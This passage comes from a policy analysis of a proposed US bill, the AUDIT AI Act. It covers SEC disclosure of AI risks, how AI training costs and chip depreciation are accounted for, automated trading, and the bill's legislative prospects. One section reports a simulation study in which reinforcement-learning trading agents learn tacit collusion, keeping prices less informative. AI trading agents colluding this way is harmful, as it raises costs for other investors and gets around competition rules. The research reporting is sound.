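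The committee focused mainly on how AI affects a business, while the bill is about what a business needs in order to keep using AI. The committee also wanted to fit its guidance into existing items of Regulation S-K, such as those on the business description and management's discussion, but the bill would create a separate section. The D&O Diary criticised the committee for not expressly asking companies to disclose the risks of AI, which the bill would do.

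SEC chairman Atkins (2025) rejected the recommendation at the same meeting, arguing in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* that the existing rules had lasted because they rely on materiality "rather than on ever-expanding checklists".

Commissioner Hester Peirce (2025), in *Iceboxes And Soapboxes*, gave more detailed objections. She argued that a young company with a handful of employees uses AI differently from a global one, so differences between their disclosures may accurately reflect how they use it. She also asked why the SEC should define a technology that is still changing, and argued that the SEC has no authority to require immaterial disclosures unless Congress tells it to. The AUDIT AI Act would largely answer the last objection because it is an instruction from Congress.

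The commissioners did not all agree on the recommendation. Caroline Crenshaw, the only Democrat among them, called it "very helpful" in *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (2025). But she was about to leave, and Crowell & Moring expected the Commission to have only Republican members by the end of the year.

Since then, the SEC's leaders have talked about shortening risk disclosures. At a Texas university on 17 February 2026, Atkins said that companies could focus on risks "more distinctive to their business" if they did not have to list nearly everything that might go wrong, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026). He suggested that the SEC or companies could publish the risks common to most businesses separately from the annual report, or that the SEC could protect companies from lawsuits for failing to mention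 the effects of widely publicised events.

James Moloney, who heads the SEC division that reviews company filings, supported Atkins at the same event. JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* reports that both also criticised "regulation by shaming", meaning disclosure rules that push companies into adopting particular practices. If the bill passed soon, people with these views would write the rule.

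### A standard list or a general principle

Atkins and Peirce prefer principles-based rules, which require companies to disclose whatever is material and let them decide what that is. Prescriptive rules list the subjects companies must cover. In practice the two overlap. The securities law blog freewritings.law called the committee's recommendation "fairly prescriptive", while Intelligize's *SEC Committee Push for AI Disclosures Sparks Regulatory Deja Vu* described it as an attempt at principles-based rules.

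An invented example shows why investors might want a list. Two software companies each have $1 billion of revenue and $100 million of profit. One pays $300 million a year to a single model developer, and the other pays $20 million to several. If model prices rise by half and nothing else changes, the first company makes a loss of $50 million, while the second still makes a profit of $90 million. Today both could truthfully write that they depend on outside AI models and that higher prices could harm their results, and an investor could not tell the companies apart from those statements.

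A standard section would show how much companies depend on outside models only if it required figures. If the SEC merely asked companies to "discuss" that dependence, they could all copy the same sentence into the new section. A better rule would require each company to report what share of its spending on models goes to its largest supplier, and its model costs as a percentage of revenue.

Some evidence suggests that specific disclosures help. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports whose risk factors contained more names, numbers and other particulars, and that analysts could assess those companies' risks better. In 1997 the SEC began requiring companies to give figures on how changes in interest rates, exchange rates and commodity prices could affect them. *The Effect of Mandated Market Risk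 Disclosures on Trading Volume Sensitivity* (Linsmeier, Thornton and colleagues, 2002) found that trading in companies' shares then reacted less to such changes. The paper attributes this to investors becoming less uncertain about the effects and disagreeing about them less. But the SEC let companies choose among three ways of presenting the figures, which made them harder to compare.

The case for principles is stronger when a company has an unusual risk. Chegg's problem in 2023 would not have fitted any of the bill's five subjects, but the general rule on material risks could cover it. The SEC can also act against misleading statements about AI without a special rule. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation, which sold ordering systems for drive-through restaurants, had misled investors about its AI. For a time Presto had not disclosed that the technology belonged to another company.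 But Presto faced action partly because it had promoted the product heavily, and a company that says little about its models is much less likely to face such a case.

Atkins's weakest claim is that principles avoid boilerplate. Item 105 is a principles-based rule that calls for specific risks and discourages general ones, yet companies' disclosures under it are so long and generic that Atkins wants to change them. Mondaq's *SEC Chair Signals Support for State Corporate Law Competition* explains that Atkins blames lawsuits rather than the rule, and he is probably right. But companies would have the same reason to write defensively in a standard AI section. Requiring figures, such as model costs, would help because a company can't copy them from a rival.

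Cost is a reasonable objection, but the total depends on how many companies have to comply. Peirce (2023), opposing the cybersecurity rule, cited an estimate that it would cost companies up to $523 million at first and $308 million a year afterwards. The SEC considered this much too high. Even at that estimate, the yearly cost would average about $44,000 per company for 7,000 companies. The AI section would apply to fewer companies, and many of them already track what they spend on models and computing. A small company that had to start collecting the figures would pay more relative to its size.

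A fixed list is most likely to fail by going out of date. Researchers at Stanford introduced the term "foundation model" only in 2021, so a list written in 2020 would probably have missed the first of the bill's subjects. If good models become cheap and interchangeable, dependence on one developer may soon matter much less than it does now. The SEC faced a similar problem in 1998, when it told companies to disclose how they were preparing for the "millennium bug", a fault that might make computers misread the year 2000. Those disclosures were useful for about two years. The SEC's instructions were guidance, which it could let lapse, but a list in a statute stays until Congress changes it.

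The AUDIT AI Act could deal with this by requiring the SEC to review the list every few years and allowing it to add or drop subjects. Companies could also skip any subject that is immaterial to them, as long as they say so. Item 105 lets a company leave out an immaterial risk without comment, so readers can't tell whether it considered the risk.

Atkins's idea of publishing common risks separately would fit well with such a section. The SEC could publish the general warnings about AI once, and each company would report only its own suppliers, costs and legal claims, possibly in a single page. Companies would still worry about lawsuits, so they would probably keep repeating the general warnings unless the SEC promised that they could rely on the shared ones in court.

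## What the SEC would have to study: AI accounting and automated trading

The AI risk section would cover a company's spending on models and computing. How that spending affects profit depends on accounting rules, which the bill would direct the SEC to study. According to IANS, the SEC would examine how companies account for model-training costs, what happens when a model becomes obsolete, how long companies assume AI hardware will last, and whether they should report AI revenue and capital spending separately. Press accounts of the bill give no deadline for the study.

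### Training costs and obsolete models

Suppose a company spends $3 billion training a model in 2027, then earns $2 billion a year from it, after running costs, in 2028 and 2029. If it treats training as an expense, it reports a $3 billion loss in 2027 and a $2 billion profit in each of the next two years. If it treats the model as an asset and spreads the cost over the two years of use, it reports no profit or loss in 2027 and a $500 million profit in each of the next two years. Total profit over the three years is $1 billion either way.

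American companies mostly have to use the first method, because US rules treat research and development as an immediate expense, with exceptions for software. The cost of software for sale becomes an asset once the company has shown that the product is technically feasible, usually shortly before release. Costs can become an asset earlier for software that a company runs itself, including to provide a cloud service. Customers reach many AI models through the cloud, so companies have some room for judgement in how they account for the later stages of training. International standards go further and require companies to record development costs as an asset once they can show, among other things, that the product will probably make money.

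The current American approach can make a growing AI developer look worse than it is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that each model could be profitable on its own while the company lost money, because the company was already paying to train a larger one. An investor who sees only the total loss can't tell such a company from one whose models never earn back their cost.

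But treating training as an asset would require companies to predict how long a model will stay competitive, and they have a strong reason to be optimistic. In the 1990s the internet provider AOL spread the cost of recruiting subscribers over later years, which let it report profits while it spent heavily on free trial disks. In 1996 it abandoned the practice and wrote off $385 million, more than all the profits it had ever reported.

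It is also hard to say which costs belong to a model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that only a minority of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, many of which presumably failed. A company could make its model look cheap or expensive depending on how many of those experiments it counted.

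A company that has already expensed the cost of training a model has nothing to write off when a better one appears. Obsolete models mainly affect the accounts of companies that bought them. A company that acquires an AI developer normally records the developer's finished technology as an asset, and may have to write it down if a rival's technology overtakes it.

The SEC could reasonably conclude that companies should keep expensing most training but disclose how much they spend on it each year. Investors could then make their own assumptions about how long a model will earn money. The disclosed spending would still depend on an estimate of how long servers last, because a company that trains models on its own servers counts part of the servers' cost as a training cost. If it assumes that the servers will last longer, its models appear cheaper to train.

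### How the assumed life of a server changes profit

A company that buys a server spreads the cost over the server's expected life instead of counting the whole price as an expense in the year of purchase. This is called depreciation, and the usual method charges the same amount each year.

At the end of 2025, Alphabet owned servers and network equipment that had cost roughly $120 billion. Spreading a $120 billion cost evenly over six years adds $20 billion a year to expenses, while spreading it over three adds $40 billion a year. A company that chose three years instead of six would report $20 billion less pre-tax profit in each of the first three years and $20 billion more in each of the next three. The choice doesn't change how much cash the company spends. It doesn't change the tax bill either, because American tax law has its own depreciation rules.

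The effect is larger for a company that keeps buying servers. The table shows the yearly expense for a hypothetical company that buys $120 billion of them at the start of every year.

| Year | Expense with six-year lives | Expense with three-year lives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| 2 | $40 billion | $80 billion | $40 billion |
| 3 | $60 billion | $120 billion | $60 billion |
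| 4 | $80 billion | $120 billion | $40 billion |
| 5 | $100 billion | $120 billion | $20 billion |
| 6 | $120 billion | $120 billion | None |

The difference disappears in the sixth year only because the company's purchases never grow. If they kept growing, as they do during a building boom, the company with the longer assumption would report higher profits every year until growth stopped.

Large technology companies commonly depreciated servers over three or four years before they began extending their estimates of useful life, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). The table below gives the useful lives they use now, from *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026).

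| Company | Assumed life of servers | Latest change | Effect on 2025 net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five to six years | Shortened from six years to five for some equipment in 2025 | $1.0 billion lower |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Lengthened to 5.5 years for most equipment in 2025 | $2.59 billion higher |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated in the latest report | – |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated in the latest report | – |

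On 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its servers would last, while Meta lengthened its estimate. Amazon attributed its change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. A year earlier, it had raised its estimate from five years to six, which added $2.5 billion to its 2024 net income, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*.

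Changing the depreciation period by one year now has a larger effect because the companies own much more equipment. Amazon (2026) reported that the servers and networking equipment on its books at the end of 2025 had cost $172.5 billion, up from $113.2 billion a year before. Depreciating all of it over five years instead of six would add almost $6 billion a year to expenses. The actual increase would be lower, since Amazon has finished depreciating some of the equipment and already uses five years for some of the rest.

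### Do the companies assume that chips last too long?

Michael Burry, the investor who became famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, accused the large technology companies in November 2025 of extending these lives to inflate their profits. He called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. That averages about $59 billion a year across the industry, or roughly a third of Microsoft's pre-tax profit in the year to June 2026.

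Burry argued that because Nvidia releases a much better chip every two or three years, companies shouldn't assume that their equipment lasts twice that long. But a chip can remain useful after a better one appears. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they use them for that long, and that its A100 chip, introduced in 2020, was still in heavy use. According to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that software can keep older hardware productive for longer. A year earlier he had sounded more worried, explaining that Microsoft had avoided buying too many chips of one generation because it could be left with four or five years of depreciation on them.

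There is some evidence that old chips keep earning. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that customers had booked all of its A100 chips. He also said that a group of newer H100s had come off contract and been rebooked at 95% of the original price. A Google executive, Amin Vahdat, said that month that the company was fully using AI chips that were seven and eight years old. Both executives have an interest in chips being seen as long-lived, and CoreWeave has borrowed against its chips. They were also speaking during a shortage, when customers will take nearly any chip. Jensen Huang joked in early 2025 that once Nvidia's next generation was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". The Hopper generation includes the H100.

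Hard use might also wear chips out. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed each year. But many faults need only a restart, so physical wear alone would not justify a three-year life.

How quickly a chip's income falls may matter more than how long the chip works. Amazon cut its prices for renting some Nvidia chips by up to 45% in June 2025, though it raised others in January 2026. If a chip's rent falls by 30% a year, the chip earns 58% of its six-year income in the first two years. The usual accounting method spreads the chip's cost evenly, so it charges only a third of the cost in those years. This would make the owner's early profits look too high even if the chip lasted six years, so Burry could be right about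 the direction of the error even if the companies are right about how long their chips last.

Cooper disagrees with Burry's charge of dishonesty but thinks depreciation in a chip's early years may be too low. Companies may reasonably choose different lives for the same chip if they plan to replace it at different times. A company that will sell a chip after three years should also subtract the expected sale price from the cost it depreciates, which narrows the gap in depreciation between short and long lives. A company that chooses too long a life will eventually have to explain a loss. Amazon recorded about $920 million of charges on equipment it retired early, alongside the change in its estimates.

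That seems right about fraud, because the companies publish the useful lives they assume and how any change to them affects profit. But the threat of a later loss does little to restrain executives whose bonuses depend on this year's profit and who may have left by the time the loss appears.

Cooper blames two features of American accounting instead. International rules require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset separately, such as an aircraft's engines and its body, but US rules do not. A $1 billion computing cluster might have $700 million of chips that last four years and $300 million of power and cooling equipment that lasts ten. Depreciating the whole cluster over its weighted average life of 5.8 years gives an expense of about $172 million a year. Depreciating the parts separately, with the same honest estimates, gives an expense of $205 million a year for the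 first four years.

The other feature is that a company doesn't correct past profits when it changes its estimate. In the $120 billion example, a company that has used six-year lives for two years still has $80 billion to depreciate. If it then learns that the servers will last only four years in total, it must charge $40 billion in each of the two remaining years. It would have charged $30 billion a year if it had known from the start. The mistake makes profits look higher than they were in the first two years and lower in the next two.

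Investors can't rely on write-downs to reveal the problem early. Rajgopal explains that under US rules, a company writes down equipment only if the total undiscounted cash it expects from using and selling the equipment is less than its book value. For example, a company might have servers with $80 billion left to depreciate and a market value of $50 billion. It records no loss if it expects them to bring in $85 billion over the next four years, but it must record a $30 billion loss at once if it expects $75 billion. Companies usually apply the test to groups of assets, so the cash expected from profitable new chips can prevent a write-down of unprofitable old ones.

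Rajgopal had to reconstruct Meta's collection of AI chips from public information because filings do not separate AI chips from other servers. The SEC's study would do most good if it led companies to publish a table of their AI chips by year of purchase, showing the original cost, the depreciation to date, and how much they had sold or switched off. Investors could then see if a company that depreciates its chips over six years kept retiring them after four. Companies would object that rivals could work out their computing capacity, but a table in dollars, with no chip counts or locations, would reveal fairly little.

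### Separate figures for AI revenue and spending

Amazon's cloud business is a good argument for separate reporting. Until 2015, Amazon included it in a category called "other", and analysts disagreed about whether it made money. Amazon first published the business's results in April that year. They showed a healthy profit, and Amazon's share price rose 14% the next day. A company with a loss-making AI business would be less keen to publish the figures, which is a reason not to leave the choice to companies.

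Revenue from selling access to an AI model is easy to identify, but revenue is harder to classify when AI is part of another product or helps to sell it. Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to household Office subscriptions in January 2025 and raised the US price by $3 a month. It could count the extra $3, the whole subscription or only the payments of people who use Copilot as AI revenue. Meta sells very little AI, but nearly all of its revenue depends on AI because it comes from advertising, and AI chooses which advertisements people see.

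American rules already require companies to report results for each part of the business that top management reviews separately. A company that doesn't manage AI as a separate business has no separate AI results to publish. The SEC could ask only for revenue from AI products that customers pay for separately. The figures would be incomplete but comparable between companies.

Reported capital spending can depend heavily on accounting choices. In July 2026, Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026). If a lease covers most of a building's remaining life, commonly taken to mean at least 75%, companies treat it much like a purchase and call it a finance lease. A 15-year lease on a new building meets that test if the company assumes the building will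 last 15 years, but not if it assumes 25. Microsoft includes finance leases in capital spending and leaves out ordinary ones, so its forecast for 2026 fell to about $175 billion, although its investment plans had not otherwise changed. A useful standard figure would include both kinds of lease.

### What accounting studies achieve

FASB has already dealt with part of this. A standard it issued in November 2024 will require public companies to split their main expenses into components such as pay and depreciation. Most will first do so in their annual reports for 2027. Investors will then see how much depreciation falls within research and development. That figure will give them a rough idea of what AI developers spend on training with their own chips, but it will exclude the cost of rented chips.

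In September 2025 FASB also revised its rules on software that companies use themselves. From 2028, a company will have to expense the cost of such software while its development is significantly uncertain, for example because its features are new and unproven. Frontier models seem to fit that description until late in their training. Neither standard requires companies to report AI spending separately or to depreciate chips faster.

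The closest precedent for the SEC's study is the 2005 staff study of off-balance-sheet arrangements, which section 401(c) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act ordered. The staff criticised the rules on both pensions and leases. By September 2006, FASB required companies to show on their balance sheets whether their pension funds had enough money, but the new lease rules took effect only in 2019, 17 years after Congress ordered the study.

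The pension rule was easier to change because companies already calculated the shortfall for the notes to their accounts and only had to move it onto the balance sheet. For leases, FASB had to decide how to measure the debt, tried to agree on a standard with its international counterpart, and faced years of opposition from companies that would appear more indebted. Depreciation of AI chips resembles pensions in that companies already have the records. A disclosure rule could therefore follow quickly, but a change to the method of depreciation would affect every company that owns equipment and could take as long as the lease rule did.

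A crisis can speed up changes to accounting rules, though sometimes for the worse. In October 2008 Congress gave the SEC 90 days to study whether rules that valued banks' assets at market prices were making the financial crisis worse. The SEC recommended keeping the rules. Congress pressed for changes anyway, and in April 2009 FASB gave banks more freedom in valuing assets that rarely traded. If AI shares collapsed before the AUDIT AI Act's study was finished, companies might similarly argue for depreciating their assets over longer periods or writing them down by less.

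### How automated trading could distort prices

According to IANS, the yearly report on automated investment strategies would cover the risk that investors with similar systems will buy and sell together. Faisal describes its subject as how automated trading affects price discovery.

Price discovery is the process by which trading turns scattered information into a price. An investor who thinks a $100 share is worth $110 buys it, which pushes the price up. One investor may be badly wrong, but the errors of many investors partly cancel out. If 100 investors' estimates are each typically off by $10 and their errors are independent, the average is typically off by $1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the investors use similar models and data, the average is typically off by about $7, and adding thousands more investors barely reduces the error.

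Investors with similar strategies can also lose money when they all try to sell at once. In August 2007 several hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost large sums within days, while the American stock market as a whole hardly moved. One Goldman Sachs fund lost about 30% in a week. Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), concluded that one fund had probably sold its shares quickly to raise cash, which pushed prices against other funds with similar holdings and led them to sell too. The funds had developed their models separately. Holdings might overlap even more if investment firms built their systems on the same few foundation models.

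Dou, Goldstein and Ji examined a different danger in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They simulated a market in which a few AI traders knew something about an asset's true value. Other participants traded for reasons unrelated to that value, and a market maker set prices without knowing who had the information. The AI traders used reinforcement learning, trying different trades and gradually favouring those that had brought higher profits. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

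If informed traders compete, they trade heavily on what they know. This moves the price close to the true value and leaves little profit for any of them. The AI traders learned to hold back instead, and their profits stayed above the competitive level. Prices contained less information, and trading cost other investors more.

Dou and colleagues found two ways this could happen. When there was little random trading, the AI traders could infer from the price that someone had traded too aggressively. They responded by trading aggressively themselves for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. When random trading made prices too noisy for that, the traders became cautious because of a flaw in how they learned. If an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, they treated it as a bad strategy and stopped trying it, so they never learned that it usually worked. They all had this flaw, so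 they all traded less.

The second result is more worrying for regulators because it doesn't require sophisticated traders. Such collusion is also difficult to punish, since American law against price-fixing requires an agreement. But in the experiment, a few simple programs had a very long time to learn in a market whose basic rules never changed. In real markets many firms compete, they change their methods, and any of them could profit by trading more boldly than the rest. The simulation shows that such collusion is possible, but regulators would need trading data to find out whether it is happening.

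Evidence from real markets is more favorable to automation. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began updating its price quotes automatically, one group of shares at a time. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used this gradual change to isolate the effect of algorithms. For large companies, trading became cheaper and quotes reflected new information better. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) found that the fastest traders on Nasdaq mostly traded against temporary errors in prices, which helped correct them.

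Fast trading can still discourage the research that produces information. If algorithms detect an analyst's purchases and raise the price before the analyst has finished buying, the research earns less. *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (Weller, 2018) examined almost 55,000 quarterly observations of American shares and found that prices contained less of the news companies were about to announce when algorithms were more active. The findings are consistent with each other if algorithms spread existing information well but reduce the reward for finding more.

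This research is about conventional algorithms, and language models may behave differently. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve, had language models repeat a classic laboratory experiment in which people choose between relying on their own information and following other traders. They report that the models followed the crowd less than people did, although they could be led to herd when told to maximise profit. This suggests that imitation would cause fewer bubbles, but copies of one model could still make the same mistake independently. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) ran a simulated stock market with language models as traders and warned that similar prompts could lead them to act alike.

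### What the SEC could find out

A 2018 law had already required the SEC to report on the risks and benefits of algorithmic trading within 18 months. SEC staff delivered that report in August 2020, about eight months late, and concluded that algorithms had improved many aspects of trading but could make prices more volatile when markets were under stress. Yearly reports could show changes that a single study would miss, if the SEC used the same measures each year.

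How the SEC defines an automated strategy will affect what it finds. An index fund buys shares by a fixed rule, and a pension fund may use an algorithm only to split a large order that a person decided to place. Both involve automation, but regulators would learn little about AI from either. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Hedge Fund Use of AI Report* (2024) drew on information from six hedge funds, including Citadel, Renaissance Technologies and Bridgewater. The six used AI in different ways, so a simple count of "AI investors" would be of little use.

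The SEC has detailed data on trades but much less on the systems behind them. A database that it mandated in 2012 records every order for American shares and options, so the SEC can see that several firms sold the same shares in the same minute, but not whether they were using the same model. European rules require investment firms to record which algorithm made a trading decision. The SEC would need similar records, along with the name of any outside model, to tell whether firms sold together because they shared a system or because they were reacting to the same bad news.

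Warner and Kennedy's Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act would give a related task to the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The 2023 version would also have tripled the penalties for some securities violations involving AI-manipulated media. It expired with the previous Congress, and the version they reintroduced in August 2026 will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

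The council is better placed than the SEC to study a sudden crash that spreads across markets. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then largely recovered. Investigators traced the start of the fall to an automated order to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, which are contracts on the future level of the market, regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. A yearly SEC report limited to securities would have covered the fall in share prices but could have missed the order that set it off.

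## What must happen before any company has to comply

On 5 December 2026, the only recorded step for the AUDIT AI Act was its introduction, and the current Congress had about four weeks left. Neither Faisal nor IANS gives a bill number or mentions any committee action or a matching bill in the House.

### Getting through Congress

A Senate bill about the SEC normally goes to the Banking Committee, whose chair decides which bills get a hearing and a vote. Most bills get neither. In the 2023–2024 Congress, members introduced more than 15,000 bills, and 274 became law. All four sponsors of the AUDIT AI Act sit on the committee, which helps its chances.

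If the committee approves the bill, the Senate can pass it quickly as long as no senator objects. If one does, the sponsors usually need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the process can take days of the Senate's time. Warner faced an objection in the autumn. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that the Senate had passed his bills on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, but not his AI safety bill.

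The House would have to pass the same text, probably after its Financial Services Committee examined it. A companion bill in the House would save time because the committee could start work before the Senate finished.

The president could then sign the bill or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. President Trump has promised to veto the Democrats' agenda, according to PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026). A bill with Republican sponsors might escape a veto, and Trump has signed two of Kennedy's measures on securities law. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, signed in December 2020, can force Chinese companies off American exchanges if US inspectors can't check their auditors' work. The other measure, part of a defence bill signed in December 2025, makes executives of foreign companies listed in the United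 States report their trades in their company's shares. Both put demands on foreign companies, so they are weak evidence that Trump would accept new demands on American companies such as Meta or Nvidia.

The AUDIT AI Act, too, could plausibly become law as part of the defence bill. Congress passes one every year, and senators regularly attach unrelated measures to it.

### Starting again in January

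Warner wants to pass AI safety legislation first in the session after the election and hopes to advance the disclosure bill soon after, according to Faisal. The disclosure bill will almost certainly not advance until 2027, because little time remains before the current Congress ends at noon on 3 January, when every bill it has not passed lapses.

Reintroducing a bill takes little work. Warner would refile the text, the co-sponsors would sign on again, and the Senate would give the bill a new number and send it back to the committee. The sponsors could also change the text, for example to define AI infrastructure. But they would have no deadline. After their earlier bill on AI in finance lapsed, Warner and Kennedy waited 19 months to reintroduce it.

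Democrats will control the new Congress after winning both chambers in November, according to *Balance of power latest* (Miller, 2026). *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported an incomplete count that gave them 220 House seats, two more than required for a majority, and 53 Senate seats, including two independents. With 53 senators, they would need seven Republicans to reach 60 votes. The bill has two Republican sponsors.

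Elizabeth Warren, who is in line to chair the Banking Committee, would probably welcome a hearing on AI debt. But she also has a competing bill and might want to merge it with the AUDIT AI Act. A merged bill could lose the support of Kennedy and Rounds, who have not endorsed her plan to collect data from financial companies, and the Democrats can't easily do without them.

Other Democrats share the concern. On 23 November, Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, criticised the "opaque debt structures" behind the AI boom and called on Congress to rule out a bailout. Alexis (2026), in *AI regulation push gains steam ahead of midterms*, cited surveys in which majorities of both parties wanted stricter AI regulation, and reported that safety advocates expected better odds for a federal law under Democrats, though with significant hurdles. However, the campaign issues Alexis described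 were safety, jobs and the cost of data centres, and a bill about financial filings will have to compete with those for the Senate's time.

A scandal could change this quickly. WorldCom, a telecoms company, admitted on 25 June 2002 that it had hidden billions of dollars in expenses. Less than three weeks later, the Senate passed its version of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by 97 votes to none.

### The White House, the SEC and business

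The accounts by IANS and Faisal mention no opponent of the bill and no response from the White House, the SEC, any company or any trade group. The likely positions of these groups have to be inferred from what they have done on similar questions.

An executive order of December 2025 made a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI the administration's aim and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for Congress, including that it rely on existing agencies instead of creating a new AI regulator. Warner saw some good in the recommendations but thought they lacked substance (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Statement on the White House’s AI Legislative Framework*, 2026). The AUDIT AI Act fits part of the White House's advice, since it relies on the SEC and doesn't restrict how anyone builds or uses AI. But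 the White House could oppose it just because it would add to companies' paperwork.

The SEC's leaders have already rejected rules written specifically for AI. They also plan to cut back the rules that let shareholders put questions to a vote at a company's annual meeting, as Beyoud (2026) reported in September in *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*. Some investors have used these rules to ask about AI. At Apple's meeting in February 2024, a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI won 37.5% of the vote. If the SEC completes its plan, investors will have fewer ways to ask for such information, and a law requiring companies to disclose it will matter more to them.

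Business groups have opposed several comparable rules. The National Association of Manufacturers argued that a rule on minerals from war zones was too costly and should have exempted companies that used tiny amounts. The American Petroleum Institute argued that publishing oil companies' payments to foreign governments would help their competitors. In 2023 the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a rule that made companies explain why they bought back their own shares. Technology companies could adapt these arguments to the AUDIT AI Act. The argument for exempting small amounts would be strong if the SEC set no minimum size for the ventures a company had to report.

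### The 180-day deadline

Faisal is the only source for the reported 180-day deadline. SEC staff first draft a rule and analyse its costs and benefits, and the commissioners vote on whether to propose it. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment. The staff revise the draft in response, and the commissioners vote again.

Since February 2025, an executive order has also required the SEC to send its significant rules to the White House budget office for review before publishing them. The office normally has up to 90 days for each review, and it can review both the proposal and the final rule. Two full-length reviews would take all 180 days.

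The SEC's record with deadlines set by Congress is mixed.

| Subject | Law signed | Deadline | Final rule adopted | First disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-balance-sheet arrangements | 30 July 2002 | 26 January 2003 | 22 January 2003 | Financial years ending from 15 June 2003 |
| Codes of ethics and financial experts | 30 July 2002 | 26 January 2003 | 15 January 2003 | Financial years ending from 15 July 2003 |
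| Minerals from war zones | 21 July 2010 | 17 April 2011 | 22 August 2012 | Mid-2014 |
| Payments to governments by oil, gas and mining companies | 21 July 2010 | 17 April 2011 | 22 August 2012, later replaced twice | 2024 |
| Chief executive's pay compared with the median employee's | 21 July 2010 | None | 5 August 2015 | 2018 |

The SEC met the 180-day deadline for the off-balance-sheet rules with four days to spare. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave it 270 days to write the minerals rule, and it missed that deadline by 16 months, partly because the act required it to write more than 90 rules.

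The AUDIT AI Act would require the SEC to write only a few rules, so the workload would be closer to that of 2002. But in 2002 the SEC's leaders needed to show that they were cleaning up after Enron and WorldCom, whereas today's leaders think the existing rules are sufficient.

The SEC faces no penalty for missing a deadline, though someone can sue. The charity Oxfam sued over the rule on payments to governments, and in 2015 a federal judge ordered the agency to speed up. The SEC adopted a new version in June 2016, more than five years after the original deadline. Congress cancelled it in February 2017, using a law that lets it reject recent regulations by a simple majority with the president's agreement.

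Congress could avoid some of the delay by writing a requirement that takes effect without an SEC rule. Dodd-Frank did this for mine safety. Mining companies had to start reporting safety violations to investors in August 2010, a month after the law passed and 16 months before the SEC adopted its own rule. The same approach could work for naming data-centre ventures if the AUDIT AI Act defined them clearly. It would work less well for details that the bill leaves to the SEC, such as debt levels and counterparties.

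### How courts could strike the rules down

If the SEC rushes to meet the deadline, its economic analysis could be poor, and courts can throw out a rule for that reason. The law requires the SEC to consider how its rules affect efficiency, competition and companies' ability to raise money.

In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court in Washington applied this requirement strictly and struck down an SEC rule that let large, long-term shareholders put their own board candidates on the company's ballot. The court found that the SEC had framed the costs and benefits "inconsistently and opportunistically" and had not properly estimated what companies would spend on opposing these candidates. It also found that the SEC had not dealt with the concern that union and state pension funds would use the rule to win concessions unrelated to the share price.

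Dodd-Frank had allowed the SEC to write that rule but had not required it to. When Congress orders a rule, the SEC doesn't have to prove that the rule is worth having. The same court accepted the SEC's economic analysis of the minerals rule in 2014, although the agency could not put a value on the benefits. Congress had already decided that the rule would help bring peace to the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

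The AUDIT AI Act's basic requirements would have the same protection. Even if the SEC could not show that investors would gain from the duty to identify financing ventures, a court would be unlikely to strike it down. The choices the Act leaves to the SEC would be easier to challenge. If the SEC required companies to name their lenders, it would have to estimate the harm to the companies' negotiations and explain why investors needed the names. In 2013 a federal judge threw out the SEC's first rule on payments to governments, even though Congress had ordered the agency to write one. One reason was that the SEC had misread the law as requiring it to publish each company's report in full.

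Undefined terms are another weakness. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If the statute leaves "AI infrastructure" undefined, a company could persuade a judge to read it narrowly. Congress could make this much less likely by expressly giving the SEC the job of defining the term.

A court can strike down a rule for violating free speech even if Congress ordered the rule. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the Washington appeals court ruled by two to one that part of the minerals rule violated the First Amendment. That part made some companies report that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", which the majority said forced a company to condemn its own products. The rest of the rule survived, and companies still had to investigate their suppliers and file reports.

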